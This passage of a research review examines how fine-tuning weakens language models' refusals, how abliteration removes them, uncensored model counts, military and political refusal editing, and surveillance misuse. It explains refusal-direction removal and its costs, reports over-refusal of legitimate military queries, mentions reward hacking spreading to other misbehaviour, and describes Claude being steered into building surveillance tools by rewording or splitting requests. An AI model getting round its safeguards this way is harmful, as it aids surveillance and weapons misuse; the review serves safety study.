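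At the end of the request, the probe distinguished harmful from harmless requests as well in all 138 adapted models as in the originals, even in one adapted model that complied with 92% of harmful requests. This counts against the idea that the models had forgotten the difference. The result is a little weaker for requests from sources that the probe was not fitted on, where the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the original separation.

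At the last token before the answer, the probe's scores for harmful requests moved toward those for harmless ones. Cao and colleagues measured the separation between the two groups by dividing the distance between their average scores by the spread of scores within them. Models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the other models. Models that had lost more refusals tended to keep less separation (rank correlation −0.87).

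This does not establish that the shift causes the lost refusals, and Cao and colleagues don't claim that it does. Training disturbs that position in general. A probe for whether a request was long or short, which is unrelated to harm, also separated the two somewhat less well there, though its decline followed the lost refusals much less closely. The finding also fits the explanation about opening words, because the change appears where the model computes how to begin its reply.

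Guo and colleagues reach a similar picture by another method. In their account, a fine-tuned model still represents a request as harmful, but its last layers no longer route that information to a refusal. They estimate how sensitive refusals are to small changes in each block of weights. For harmful prompt *i*, let *g*ᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal with respect to the weights in the block. The sensitivity is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix

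*F* = (1/*N*) Σ *g*ᵢ*g*ᵢᵀ.

After training on 100 ordinary examples, this measure rose 11.2-fold in one block of the last layer. The same measure for correct answers to science questions rose only 1.2-fold.

Part of that rise in *F* is expected, because the gradient of a refusal's log-probability tends to grow when a model becomes unlikely to refuse. A larger *F* may therefore partly measure the loss of refusals itself. A second test has a similar weakness. Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one and recovered 96.9% of the preference for refusal words. But a model computes its next word directly from those activations, so copying them was almost certain to restore the original choice.

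The most informative evidence comes from checking which words the fine-tuned model favours at each layer. Support for refusal words still builds up through the later layers, but support for compliant words builds earlier and ends higher.

### Answering what the model would have refused

Wang, Hu and colleagues study what a model learns from its training data. If a company trains a chat model to answer harmless prompts it used to refuse, the model could learn that those particular prompts are fine, or it could learn to refuse less in general. In the second case, it would also refuse fewer harmful requests that appear nowhere in the data. This loss of refusals should then grow with the share of training prompts that the starting model would have refused, even if every prompt and answer is harmless.

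To test this, they reworded 100 ordinary questions in four ways, producing four sets that Llama-3.1-8B refused at different rates. All four sets had the same harmless answers. They trained a copy of the model on each set and scored each copy's responses to 520 harmful requests on the 1-to-5 scale.

| Training prompts refused by the starting model | Average harm score after training |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
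| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

Training on the questions in their original wording gave a score of 1.00. Each set had only one run, so the small step from 1.62 to 1.72 could be chance, but the overall trend is clear.

The researchers also built larger sets of about 1,000 such prompts for Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Llama-3.1-8B initially refused 34% of its set. After training on these sets, the models scored between 2.08 and 2.82 on the same harmful requests, compared with 1.00 to 1.13 after training on ordinary data and 4.59 to 4.74 after training on openly harmful data. A safety classifier flagged none of the new examples as harmful, so a company that screened its data this way would have found nothing to remove.

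Training a model to answer harmless prompts it used to refuse does not always make it answer harmful ones. In one comparison, Llama-3.1-8B initially refused 91% of the prompts in one dataset and 94% in another. It failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests after training on the first dataset, but only 5% after training on the second. The second dataset had less effect because a predictable surface feature triggered the refusals, so the model could learn to ignore that feature without changing the rest of its behaviour.

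The number of risky examples also matters, and it may matter more, along with the data they are mixed with, than their share of the training set. After training on 1,000 examples, Llama-3.2-3B failed to refuse 15% of harmful requests when half the examples were risky, 30% when seven-tenths were, and 94% when all were. When the researchers kept all 1,000 risky examples and added 2,000 ordinary dialogue summaries, the model still failed to refuse 96%, although only a third of the data was now risky. With 2,000 maths problems instead, the figure was 56%. These figures count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a failure to refuse. In the 96% case the average harm score was only 1.90, so many of the answers gave little help.

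If answering the prompts is what damages safety, then training on the same prompts with refusals as the answers should leave safety intact. Wang, Hu and colleagues ran this important check twice. One resulting model refused every harmless instruction they gave it and the other refused two-thirds, so they concluded that neither could settle the question.

This explanation also can't account for most of the damage from ordinary data. Llama-3.1-8B refuses only about 3% of Alpaca prompts before training, so few of Alpaca's examples could directly train the model out of refusing. Yet Cao et al. and Guo et al. both found that training on Alpaca could remove a large share of the model's refusals. A model can probably lose refusals through hard training on ordinary answers, or through even gentle training on answers to prompts it was inclined to refuse.

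### Which company data is riskiest

If the results on reworded prompts carry over to real data, a company should worry most about training examples that give legitimate answers to prompts its starting model refuses. These might include a security firm's notes on how a piece of malware spreads, or answers to a military contractor's questions about weapons or a poisons information service's questions about lethal doses. This is an inference from artificial data, and studies of particular fields only partly support it.

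The most evidence comes from medicine. Training on exam questions did no measurable damage in the adapter runs above, but chat models rarely have reason to refuse an exam question, so that result is consistent with the inference but a weak test of it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested models that other developers had already trained for medical work. They used 1,100 dangerous medical requests, such as requests about covert poisoning and deliberate overdose. Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. Among medical models built on Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 4.8% for one model, 23.9% for Aloe-Beta and 61.2% for UltraMedical.

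Li and colleagues attribute the gap between UltraMedical and Meta's chat model to the medical fine-tuning. That holds only if UltraMedical's developers started from the chat model rather than the base model.

The version of Aloe-Beta built on Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 22.6% of prompts, close to the Llama version's 23.9%. The ordinary chat versions of Llama and Qwen differed much more, at 1.6% and 20.7%. Aloe-Beta's own training therefore seems to have largely determined how often both versions refuse, regardless of how often they refused before it.

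*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two medical models with the Qwen3 models that their developers fine-tuned to make them. It tests them with Japanese conversations that build up over three turns to an unethical medical request, and scores their safety from 1 to 10. After fine-tuning, the score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The conversations use deliberate persuasion, so the drop may reflect weaker resistance to pressure as well as fewer refusals of plain requests.

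Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. They had each model plan the actions of a simulated hospital robot and gave it 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. Medical training did not significantly improve safety overall.

*CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on security data improved models' knowledge of security, with scores as high as 92.5% on one test, and made them less safe. The fine-tuned models were easier to manipulate through instructions hidden in their input and more likely to disclose sensitive information. But the data was "pseudo-malicious", deliberately imitating malicious material, so the result may overstate the effect of training on a defender's ordinary records.

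Law and finance have fewer tests. For *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, the researchers had to write their own harmful prompts, 201 for law and 142 for finance, because few standard sets existed. Training on a sensitive subject does not always make a model lose refusals. The military model EdgeRunner 20B kept its refusals after tuning.

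A more direct test would use real training data from several companies. For each company, an evaluator could count how many of the training prompts the starting model refuses, train the model, and check whether models with higher counts lose more refusals. The count alone would be useful to a company, since it takes little effort and can be done before training begins.

*SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that if one round of fine-tuning weakens safety, fine-tuning a model for several fields in turn compounds the loss. That would matter on Hugging Face, where developers adapt models that others have already adapted, and a company may inherit safety losses from a developer it has never dealt with.

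### Reinforcement learning and continued pretraining

Nearly all of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, but Cursor relied mainly on continued pretraining and reinforcement learning. Cao and colleagues say they did not test reinforcement learning, and their results may not carry over to it.

Reinforcement learning could weaken refusals less than supervised training does, because the model learns from its own answers and never has to copy someone else's way of starting one. But rewarding only finished work would train away any refusals of the training tasks, as it may have done in Composer 2. Training models to answer instead of refusing is also what weakened refusals in the supervised experiments. Some ordinary coding tasks may draw refusals, since OpenAI's filters blocked several in Cursor's tests. If a model's tasks never draw a refusal, training on them doesn't teach it to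 answer instead of refusing. These are inferences from supervised results and would need testing.

The effect of continued pretraining on refusals depends on which weights the company starts from. Cisco started from a raw model, which had few refusals to lose. A company that trains a chat model on a large body of new text risks losing more. *SafeAnchor* cites work by Ji and colleagues, who found that safety-trained models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour when trained further. A recent model might not lose every refusal this way, since some raw models already refuse about half of harmful requests.

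### Bad behaviour without a harmful request

Besides weakening a model's refusals, narrow training can make it behave badly when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Researchers call this second effect emergent misalignment. In the best-known example, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models only to write insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice and expressed hostility to people in conversations unrelated to programming.

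Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, found the same effect in Gemma3-4B, a model that reads both images and text. They trained it on 1,500 pairs of face photographs and questions, with answers full of racist stereotypes. They asked it ordinary questions about unrelated pictures, and a second model rated the worst of three answers from 0 to 100 for misaligned behaviour. The average score rose from about 1 to 71. It was 41 on text-only questions, so a company that tested an image-reading model with text alone would have underestimated the problem.

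Gulati and Raval also report that the score reached 39.12 when only a tenth of the training data was harmful. They give the same figure for an experiment with entirely harmful data and a smaller adapter. One of the two figures may be a mistake, so the finding about small amounts of harmful data needs to be replicated.

The training data in these experiments was itself bad, so they are not examples of harm from harmless data. A company could still cause the same problem by accident, for instance by training on a code archive full of security holes. Reinforcement learning may also cause it. Gulati and Raval cite a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks went on to misbehave in other ways. Cursor also caught Composer 2.5 taking shortcuts in training, but did not report testing whether this led to other misbehavior.

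Evaluators need to test models with both harmful prompts and everyday questions. Harmful prompts can show whether refusals have weakened but can miss a model that gives cruel or deceptive answers to everyday questions.

### Larger and newer models

Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The largest models had 32 billion, about a thirtieth as many as Kimi K2.5.

Within that range, the evidence on size is mixed. Cao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 with the same adapter recipe. The instruction datasets raised harmful compliance from 3% to between 23% and 34% in the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 2% to between 13% and 22% in the 32-billion one, which suggests that size gives some protection. A 30-billion-parameter model that, like Kimi, activates only some of its parameters for each token also lost refusals, and its harmful compliance ended between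 11% and 22%. But the medical version of Qwen3 that Liu and colleagues tested lost more safety at 32 billion parameters than at 8 billion, and *SafeAnchor* reports that Ji and colleagues found the return to pretraining behaviour gets stronger with size.

Nakao and Takemoto found that larger and newer open-weight models were safer to begin with, but this doesn't show how well those models retain their refusals after further training. Guo and colleagues leave the behaviour of much larger models as an open question.

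Fine-tuning can also make a model almost stop writing out its reasoning before it answers. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the instruction datasets, and in eight of the nine runs, no more than 17 of 676 answers contained a completed block of reasoning. If a developer trained such a model to consider safety while it reasons, a company that fine-tunes it on short, direct answers could remove that step. Cao and colleagues could not tell how much refusals had changed, because the original model reasoned before it answered and the fine-tuned one mostly did not.

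Results from 8-billion-parameter models are a good reason to test a trillion-parameter model, but they aren't enough to predict how many refusals it will lose. Composer 2 differs even more from the models tested, because Cursor updated all of its weights and trained it for far longer than the 200 steps that Cao and colleagues used.

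## Refusals removed or rewritten on purpose

People train or edit open-weight models to change what they refuse for different reasons. Some want a model that refuses almost nothing. An army or a security firm may want to keep most refusals and remove only those that get in the way of its staff. Others object to political censorship, chiefly in Chinese models, and want a model that answers questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings directly but still refuses questions about nerve gas. Only the first group would be fully satisfied with a model that answers everything, so the others have to check which refusals were removed, as well as how many.

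### The refusal direction

Much of this work builds on a 2024 paper by Andy Arditi and colleagues, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The points for requests the model is about to refuse tend to fall in a different region from the points for requests it is about to answer. The refusal direction runs from the region of answered requests to the region of refused ones.

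Arditi and colleagues showed that this direction in a model's activations helps cause refusals and is not just a by-product of them. When they suppressed it, chat models stopped refusing most harmful requests, and when they strengthened it, the models refused harmless ones. Abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration", makes the suppression permanent by editing the weights, and it leaves most of the model's knowledge in place.

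To the extent that refusals on every subject depend on a single direction, weakening that direction so the model will answer an army engineer's question about explosives also makes the model more likely to answer a bomber's. The direction also isn't fully separate from the rest of what the model does, so removing refusals can make the model worse at other tasks.

### Models that refuse almost nothing

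Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup founded in 2025, is named after the technique. On 31 August 2026 it launched a model built on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai had released earlier that month. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that the company advertised the model for offensive security work that other models decline. A spokesperson said that the company's models still won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm.

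Abliteration argues on its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, that refusals block its customers' legitimate work. It names as customers security testers, defence contractors, machine-learning researchers, and the trust-and-safety teams that keep abuse off online platforms. A trust-and-safety team, for example, may need thousands of examples of harassment to train a filter, and most chat models won't write them. Customers use the model on Abliteration's servers and write their own rules, and a gateway then allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates each request. In effect, Abliteration removes most refusals from the weights and lets each customer add back the ones it wants as a service-level safeguard.

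Venice.ai, a business similar to Abliteration, sells access to many models. It paid a well-known hobbyist developer to make an uncensored version of a Mistral model, and reports that this version refuses 2.2% of requests.

Hugging Face hosts thousands of models that people describe as uncensored, but the counts depend on the definition. Among models published there between January 2024 and early March 2026, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, most of which other accounts made so that the models would run on ordinary computers. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) had already counted 11,598 by March 2025, but the most downloaded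 model in that count is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a raw model that Mistral itself released and from which nobody had removed anything.

10a Labs found that people published about 89 original uncensored models a month until November 2025, when a new tool automated most of the work, and about 338 a month after that. Models of Chinese origin made up 1% of new uncensored models at the start of 2024 and have made up roughly half since the spring of 2025. 10a Labs attributes this increase to the wide use of Qwen, not to a preference for Chinese models among the people who remove refusals.

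A label such as "uncensored" doesn't show how much a model refuses. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with 74% of unsafe requests. The person who uploaded one edited version of GLM-5.3 claims that it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic removed the same model's restrictions in a test and found that it then complied with every request in Anthropic's set. In a pilot test of terrorism-related prompts, Hadley (2026, *CTC Sentinel*) found that two models stripped of their restrictions complied with 89% and 100% of the prompts. Across all 27 models in the pilot, 57% of responses were full refusals.

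### What removal costs

Removing a model's refusals is cheap. Hadley cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers spent less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to about 1%. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that an expert used less than $500 of computing and about ten hours to cut the trillion-parameter model's refusals on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 100% to 5%. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5. The experiment didn't test how Cursor's training changed Kimi's refusals, but it shows that a company with a fraction of Cursor's budget could remove nearly all of them.

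Removing refusals can also make a model less capable, though the evidence varies. In *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents*, Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026) suppressed the refusal direction in four families of open-weight models and tested the models as agents that carry out tasks with tools. The share of harmful tasks the models refused fell from 29–85% to 0–3%, while their general knowledge and skill with tools stayed largely intact.

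A publicly available edited version of Google's Gemma 3 12B did worse. EdgeRunner, a company that makes AI for the military, found that the edit raised the share of sensitive military questions the model answered from 42% to 96%, but scores on seven general tests fell by an average of 12%, and by 28% on a test of graduate-level science. Abliteration says its version of GLM-5.3 reasons and codes as well as the original. That is possible, but the Gemma result is a good reason to run both versions on the same tests before believing it.

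### Fitting refusals to a profession

EdgeRunner's study of military refusals is the most detailed account of a company trying to remove the refusals that block one profession. The company's models are meant to run on laptops and other devices without a network connection. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes the starting point, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fine-tuned on 1.6 million question-and-answer records that language models had written from military manuals and websites. The fine-tuned model matched or beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 on most of the paper's military tests, with almost no measurable loss on general ones.

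*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, March 2026) reports tests of what that model and others would refuse. EdgeRunner asked US Army veterans, led by one with 20 years in the Special Forces, for realistic and common questions that a model might treat as unsafe. The veterans wrote 221 queries without help from AI. The researchers ran these through 31 public models and three military ones, and sorted each response as an answer, a refusal, a deflection, a statement that the model lacked the information, or a blank.

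Training on military material had not changed how often gpt-oss-20b refused. It answered 3.0% of the queries both before and after. This is an important exception to the drops in refusals that other researchers measured after training on harmless data. EdgeRunner's training method may explain it. Its researchers got their best results from very small updates, each averaged over more than a thousand records. The records also came from published manuals, which, like medical exam questions, may have given the model little to refuse.

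The public models varied enormously.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.3% | 42.7% | 3.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 28.5% | 64.6% | 6.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 22.3% | 73.5% | 3.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.2% |
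| MiniMax M2 | 8.7% | 69.7% | 21.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 97.3% | 0.8% |

Chinese and American models both appear near the top and bottom of the table, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to where it falls. The versions of Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning differ by more than 40 points, so whether a model reasons before it answers can matter as much as who made it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned a blank for 12.8% of the queries, which the researchers attribute to a filter on the service and not to the model.

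EdgeRunner's third military model, a fine-tuned version of the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.2, answered 63.7%. The researchers didn't test the unmodified Mistral model, which may have answered just as many, so it is unclear whether the military tuning made a difference. The gpt-oss comparison, the only one that tested a model both before and after tuning, suggests that the tuning had little effect.

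### How much editing is worth it

FitzGerald and colleagues then edited the weights of the gpt-oss-based model to suppress its refusal direction. They made a series of versions, from barely changed to heavily edited, and ran each through the 221 queries, ten military skill tests and seven general ones. They also recorded how many of a separate set of general harmful requests each version refused. These are some of the versions:

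| Military queries answered | General harmful requests refused | Average change, military tests | Average change, general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (unedited) | Not given | – | – |
| 29.6% | 87% | +0.3% | −0.8% |
| 69.5% | 57% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| 88.2% | 40% | −7.1% | −3.8% |
| 93.1% | 10% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| 82.7% | 4% | −34.2% | −10.3% |

The main result is a version that answers 69.5% of the queries, a gain of 66.5 points, with an average loss of 2% on the military tests. Larger gains came with much larger losses. A version that answers 93.1% lost 14.3% on average, and 28% on a test about personnel matters. The most heavily edited version answered fewer of the queries than that and did far worse on everything else. In the mistakes that only heavily edited models made, the researchers found that the reasoning was as long as usual but more often wrong.

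Whether a heavier edit is worth it depends on how often soldiers ask this kind of question. Let *s* be the share of a user's questions that resemble the 221, *r* the share of those that the model answers, and *d* its relative loss of accuracy. If the model answers all other questions, then the correct answers it gives, as a fraction of what the unedited model would give if it never refused, come to

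(1 − *d*)(1 − *s* + *sr*).

For the unedited model this is 1 − 0.97*s*, for the 69.5% version 0.98(1 − 0.305*s*), and for the 93.1% version 0.857(1 − 0.069*s*). The lighter edit beats no edit once about 3% of the questions are sensitive. The heavier edit beats the lighter one only when more than about half are. These comparisons assume the model loses accuracy on sensitive questions at the same rate as on the tests, and that a wrong answer is no worse than a refusal. For a medic asking about a dose, a wrong answer could be much worse than a refusal, which would make both edits harder to justify.

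The veterans chose queries that a model was likely to refuse, so the test doesn't measure *s*. A model that answers 3% of these queries may answer nearly everything else a soldier asks in a normal week.

The answer rates may also be a little high, because a response that avoided the question without using a stock phrase such as "I can't" would count as an answer. The researchers first searched each response for such phrases, and passed it to a judging model only if they found one. They had tried using the judge alone, but it labelled many full answers as refusals, apparently because the unsafe content triggered its own safety training. Three different judges agreed with one another at least 98.6% of the time, which suggests that the choice of judge made little difference but doesn't show that their labels were correct.

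A larger problem is that the set has no clearly illegitimate requests. FitzGerald and colleagues describe every query as legitimate, so a model that would answer anything would score a perfect 100%. An army has its own idea of an illegitimate request, such as help with harassing a fellow soldier or hiding the killing of prisoners. A test would need both kinds of query to show that a model's refusals fit the profession.

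The version that answered most of the military queries still refused 57% of the general harmful requests, so the edit removed more of the refusals that EdgeRunner wanted to lose. This may be because the veterans' questions were less blatant than the general requests, so a light edit was enough to get them answered. A heavier edit led the model to answer 93.1% of the military queries, but it then refused only 10% of the general harmful requests. Those requests also guided the editing, so a fresh set might give somewhat different figures. The pattern is still what one would expect of a blunt technique, since many refusals that the army might want to keep happen to survive light suppression but not heavy suppression.

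EdgeRunner's researchers call editing a stopgap and recommend doing all of a military model's post-training from scratch, without the safety examples that teach it to refuse military questions. They say that models should keep many other safety behaviours, such as those on impersonation and private information. The study measures only how well existing refusals can be removed, and doesn't test this new refusal policy for soldiers.

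### Removing political censorship

Chinese developers train their models under rules that forbid public AI services in China from generating, among other things, content that incites subversion of state power. When people outside China run the same weights, the models often still refuse questions about Chinese politics or repeat the government's position. Several companies have tried to remove this behaviour without changing the rest of the model.

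In February 2025, Perplexity published R1 1776, an early attempt to remove refusals from a model. It had experts list about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, collected some 40,000 prompts on them in several languages, and trained DeepSeek R1 on factual answers. It then tested the model on more than 1,000 examples and reported that it answered freely and reasoned as well as before. The announcement focused on these two results, which don't show whether the model still refused to help with a crime.

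Two months later Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1, its own version of DeepSeek R1. Microsoft trained it on about 350,000 examples covering blocked topics and about 110,000 examples of safe behaviour, including refusals, from a public dataset. Microsoft reported that the model answered 99.3% of prompts on blocked topics, about as many as R1 1776, and produced less harmful content on HarmBench than either R1 1776 or the original. If those figures are right, a company can remove most political refusals and strengthen safety refusals in the same round of training.

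*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026) collects results from two more companies that released modified Qwen models in October 2026. One of them, Interpretic AI, edited the weights of Qwen3.8-27B. It tested both versions on 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese, and a judging model labelled 98 of the original model's answers as censored, compared with four of the edited model's. Interpretic didn't name the judge or publish its method, and it warned that a substantive answer may still be wrong. The researchers who wrote the questions had found that Chinese models answered less often and that their answers were shorter and less accurate, so a model that no longer refuses may give the official version of events instead.

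The other company, Hirundo, used further training to remove the political behaviour of Qwen3-Coder, a programming model. On Hirundo's own set of 500 questions, the share of answers containing censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0%.

Hirundo also looked for political bias in responses to non-political requests. It had the original model write the same web service many times, changing only the sentence that named the client. Attacks succeeded against 70% of the services written for an American defence contractor and 59% of those written for a Chinese one. Counting only refusals would not have revealed this gap. After the further training, the main gaps were no longer statistically significant, though at least one other gap was. Hirundo tested only one task, which it chose from 11 because it showed the clearest gap, and it can't say whether anyone introduced the bias deliberately.

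As of 1 November, anoni.net had found no outside replication of either company's figures. Both companies measured models that they publish themselves, so their results are best treated as provisional.

The clearest evidence that a company removed censorship without weakening safety refusals is for MAI-DS-R1. Microsoft reported that safety improved, although this too is a developer's test of its own model. In Microsoft's comparison, R1 1776 was less safe than MAI-DS-R1, but that could be because Microsoft added safety examples, not because Perplexity's training weakened safety refusals. R1 also had fewer safety refusals to lose than most models, judging by its place at the top of EdgeRunner's table. The two Qwen models' low censorship scores don't show whether they kept their safety refusals. The effect on safety may depend on whether political and safety refusals share a direction inside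 the model. If they do, an edit aimed at one will tend to weaken the other, and training on examples of both, as Microsoft did, is safer.

A useful test would give the original and the modified model three sets of prompts in several languages: censored political questions, plainly harmful requests, and harmless questions that resemble each kind. The SpeechMap project found in 2025 that Qwen3 censored most thoroughly in Chinese, and an edit that Interpretic tested only in Chinese could behave differently in English or Finnish.

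### The argument for removing refusals

The case for removing refusals has three premises: the people who use such models have legitimate reasons, refusals hinder them, and other controls can replace the refusals. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that a model without them is only "an answering machine". He also says that removing a model's refusals doesn't mean anyone will misuse it.

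One argument for removing refusals is that the users are legitimate, and many of them clearly are. EdgeRunner's veterans wrote questions that soldiers ask, and it would be perverse to build a military model that answers only 3% of them. But the model has no way to verify who is asking. Hadley gave models the same terrorism-related requests with different stated reasons, and compliance rose from 17% when the user admitted to wanting to cause harm to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher, which anyone can do. A developer can rely on its users' good intentions only if it controls who they are, as EdgeRunner could with a closed military model. Someone who uploads a model with its refusals removed to Hugging Face can't control who uses it.

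Some evidence about who uses public uncensored models comes from 10a Labs, which found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning they were for hacking, fraud, malware or something similar, and the other 75% as ambiguous because they could have malicious or legitimate uses. A single language model classified the applications, nobody checked its accuracy, and the figures count projects rather than people. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly all users are professionals whose work has been held up by refusals.

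Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can strip a model themselves, but he sees a difference between that and giving everyone a stripped model. A defender of removal can reply that publishing one adds little, because criminals will do the work themselves for a few hundred dollars. The 10a Labs data supports Woodward. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, as stripped models became easier to install and months before the number of such models surged. This suggests that convenience matters, and that publishing a stripped model in an easy format does add something.

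Defenders also say that the information is on the internet anyway. To test this, Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, compared models' responses with what a competent person could find through web searches. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one response about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the search results. This counts against the defenders' claim, but at least 13 of those 15 models had not had their refusals removed, so models with ordinary refusals were already providing some of this material.

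There is good evidence that refusals hurt companies in some settings. Wright reports that customers complained when Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless questions about biology and security. Hugging Face's investigators turned to a Chinese model when American ones would not analyse malicious code. But companies have remedies other than removing refusals, such as starting from a model that refuses less. EdgeRunner's Mistral-based model answered nearly as many military queries as its edited model, and Llama 4 Scout answered more than half without any military training.

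Removing refusals doesn't reliably make a model more useful, either. *Abliterated, but Better?* (2026) compared models with and without their refusals removed as security agents and found no uniform benefit. It also describes an earlier study by David and Gervais, in which removal brought large gains in some model families and worse performance in others. Some of the models had not refused anything before removal, so it could not help them. Because removal can make a model less capable, a company should first count how many of its staff's requests the starting model refuses.

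Whether other controls suffice depends on who holds them. A bank that runs a model with its refusals removed, behind its own filters and for its own staff, may be safer than one that relies on a chat model's refusals, because the bank can change its rules overnight and see who broke them. Abliteration offers its customers a similar arrangement, but the customer writes the rules and receives the log of every decision. Abliteration advertises that it retains nothing by default. Such a system can stop a company's employees from misusing the model, but it does little when the customer itself is dishonest.

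Hadley points out that none of this applies once someone runs a stripped model on private hardware. Hugging Face can remove a model, and in October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had marketed for offensive hacking, but Stokel-Walker found others still on the site, some from the same uploader. One account had published 936 compressed copies of uncensored models before its profile disappeared from Hugging Face, and 10a Labs reports that those models still circulate through other people's copies.

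The refusals in an ordinary open-weight model are also weak protection, since anyone with a few hundred dollars can remove them. That weakens the objection but doesn't establish the premise, which depends on the other controls working. Abliteration seems unwilling to rely completely on those controls. It lets customers decide what to allow on hacking and weapons, but it has kept its own ban on text about child sexual abuse and self-harm.

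## Requests to help with surveillance

Requests for help with surveillance are often much harder for a model to recognise than requests for text about child sexual abuse, which Abliteration's models still refuse and which a model can usually recognise from the request alone. Surveillance requests involve identifying, locating, monitoring or classifying people, mostly through ordinary tasks such as linking records, recognising faces and summarising posts. This work becomes abusive because of its purpose, the people it targets or a lack of legal authority, and a model usually has only the user's account of these.

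Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 13*, summarising a New York Times article, describes a Chinese police dashboard with nearly 12,000 entries, apparently meant for officials in the city of Zhangjiakou. The system combined passport details, phone numbers, financial data and camera footage. Some entries were for people labelled as fugitives and others were for foreign journalists, so a programmer who made its searches faster would have helped officials search for both groups.

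### Three test cases

Suppose a retailer asks a model for code that finds refund claims from different accounts that share an address or bank card. The model should help, because the purpose is to stop fraud, the targets are accounts with suspicious claims, and the retailer is probably entitled to check its own records. If the retailer later searches its employees' social media accounts for union organisers, the code may be identical even though the purpose and the targets have changed.

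Suppose a detective wants to match a suspect's call records to locations and says a court has issued a warrant. The request is legitimate if the warrant exists and covers those records, but the model can't check either. It can still limit its help to the person and dates the detective named, and be wary of a later request to drop those limits.

It is sometimes unsettled whether police have the legal authority to carry out surveillance. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 12* reports that police in Delhi scanned a large youth protest with facial recognition, and that activists have asked the courts whether this was constitutional. An AI company may also set its own limits on how police use its models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, surveillance and the next frontier of AI privacy* (2025) discusses a report that Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for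 certain kinds of law-enforcement surveillance.

In the third case, a security agency wants a system that ranks citizens by how critical their posts are and sends the top names to local officers. The request fails on both purpose and targets because it singles people out for their opinions. The system may well be legal in the agency's own country, but legality can't be the only test, because a model that always deferred to local law would be most useful to the governments with the most repressive laws.

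A model can easily recognise the third case if someone describes the whole system. But the agency can use one session to ask for a program that sorts posts by topic, and another to ask for one that matches usernames to phone numbers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on accounts the company banned, describes something similar. Two units linked to Iranian security agencies used its model Claude, which refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but complied with many of their requests for surveillance software. One resulting tool was a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times utility, that collected people's identities from social networks.

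Rewording a request can also be enough to get past a refusal. In a Chinese case in the same report, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest and dissent. After another prompt, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control".

### The Dictatorship Eval

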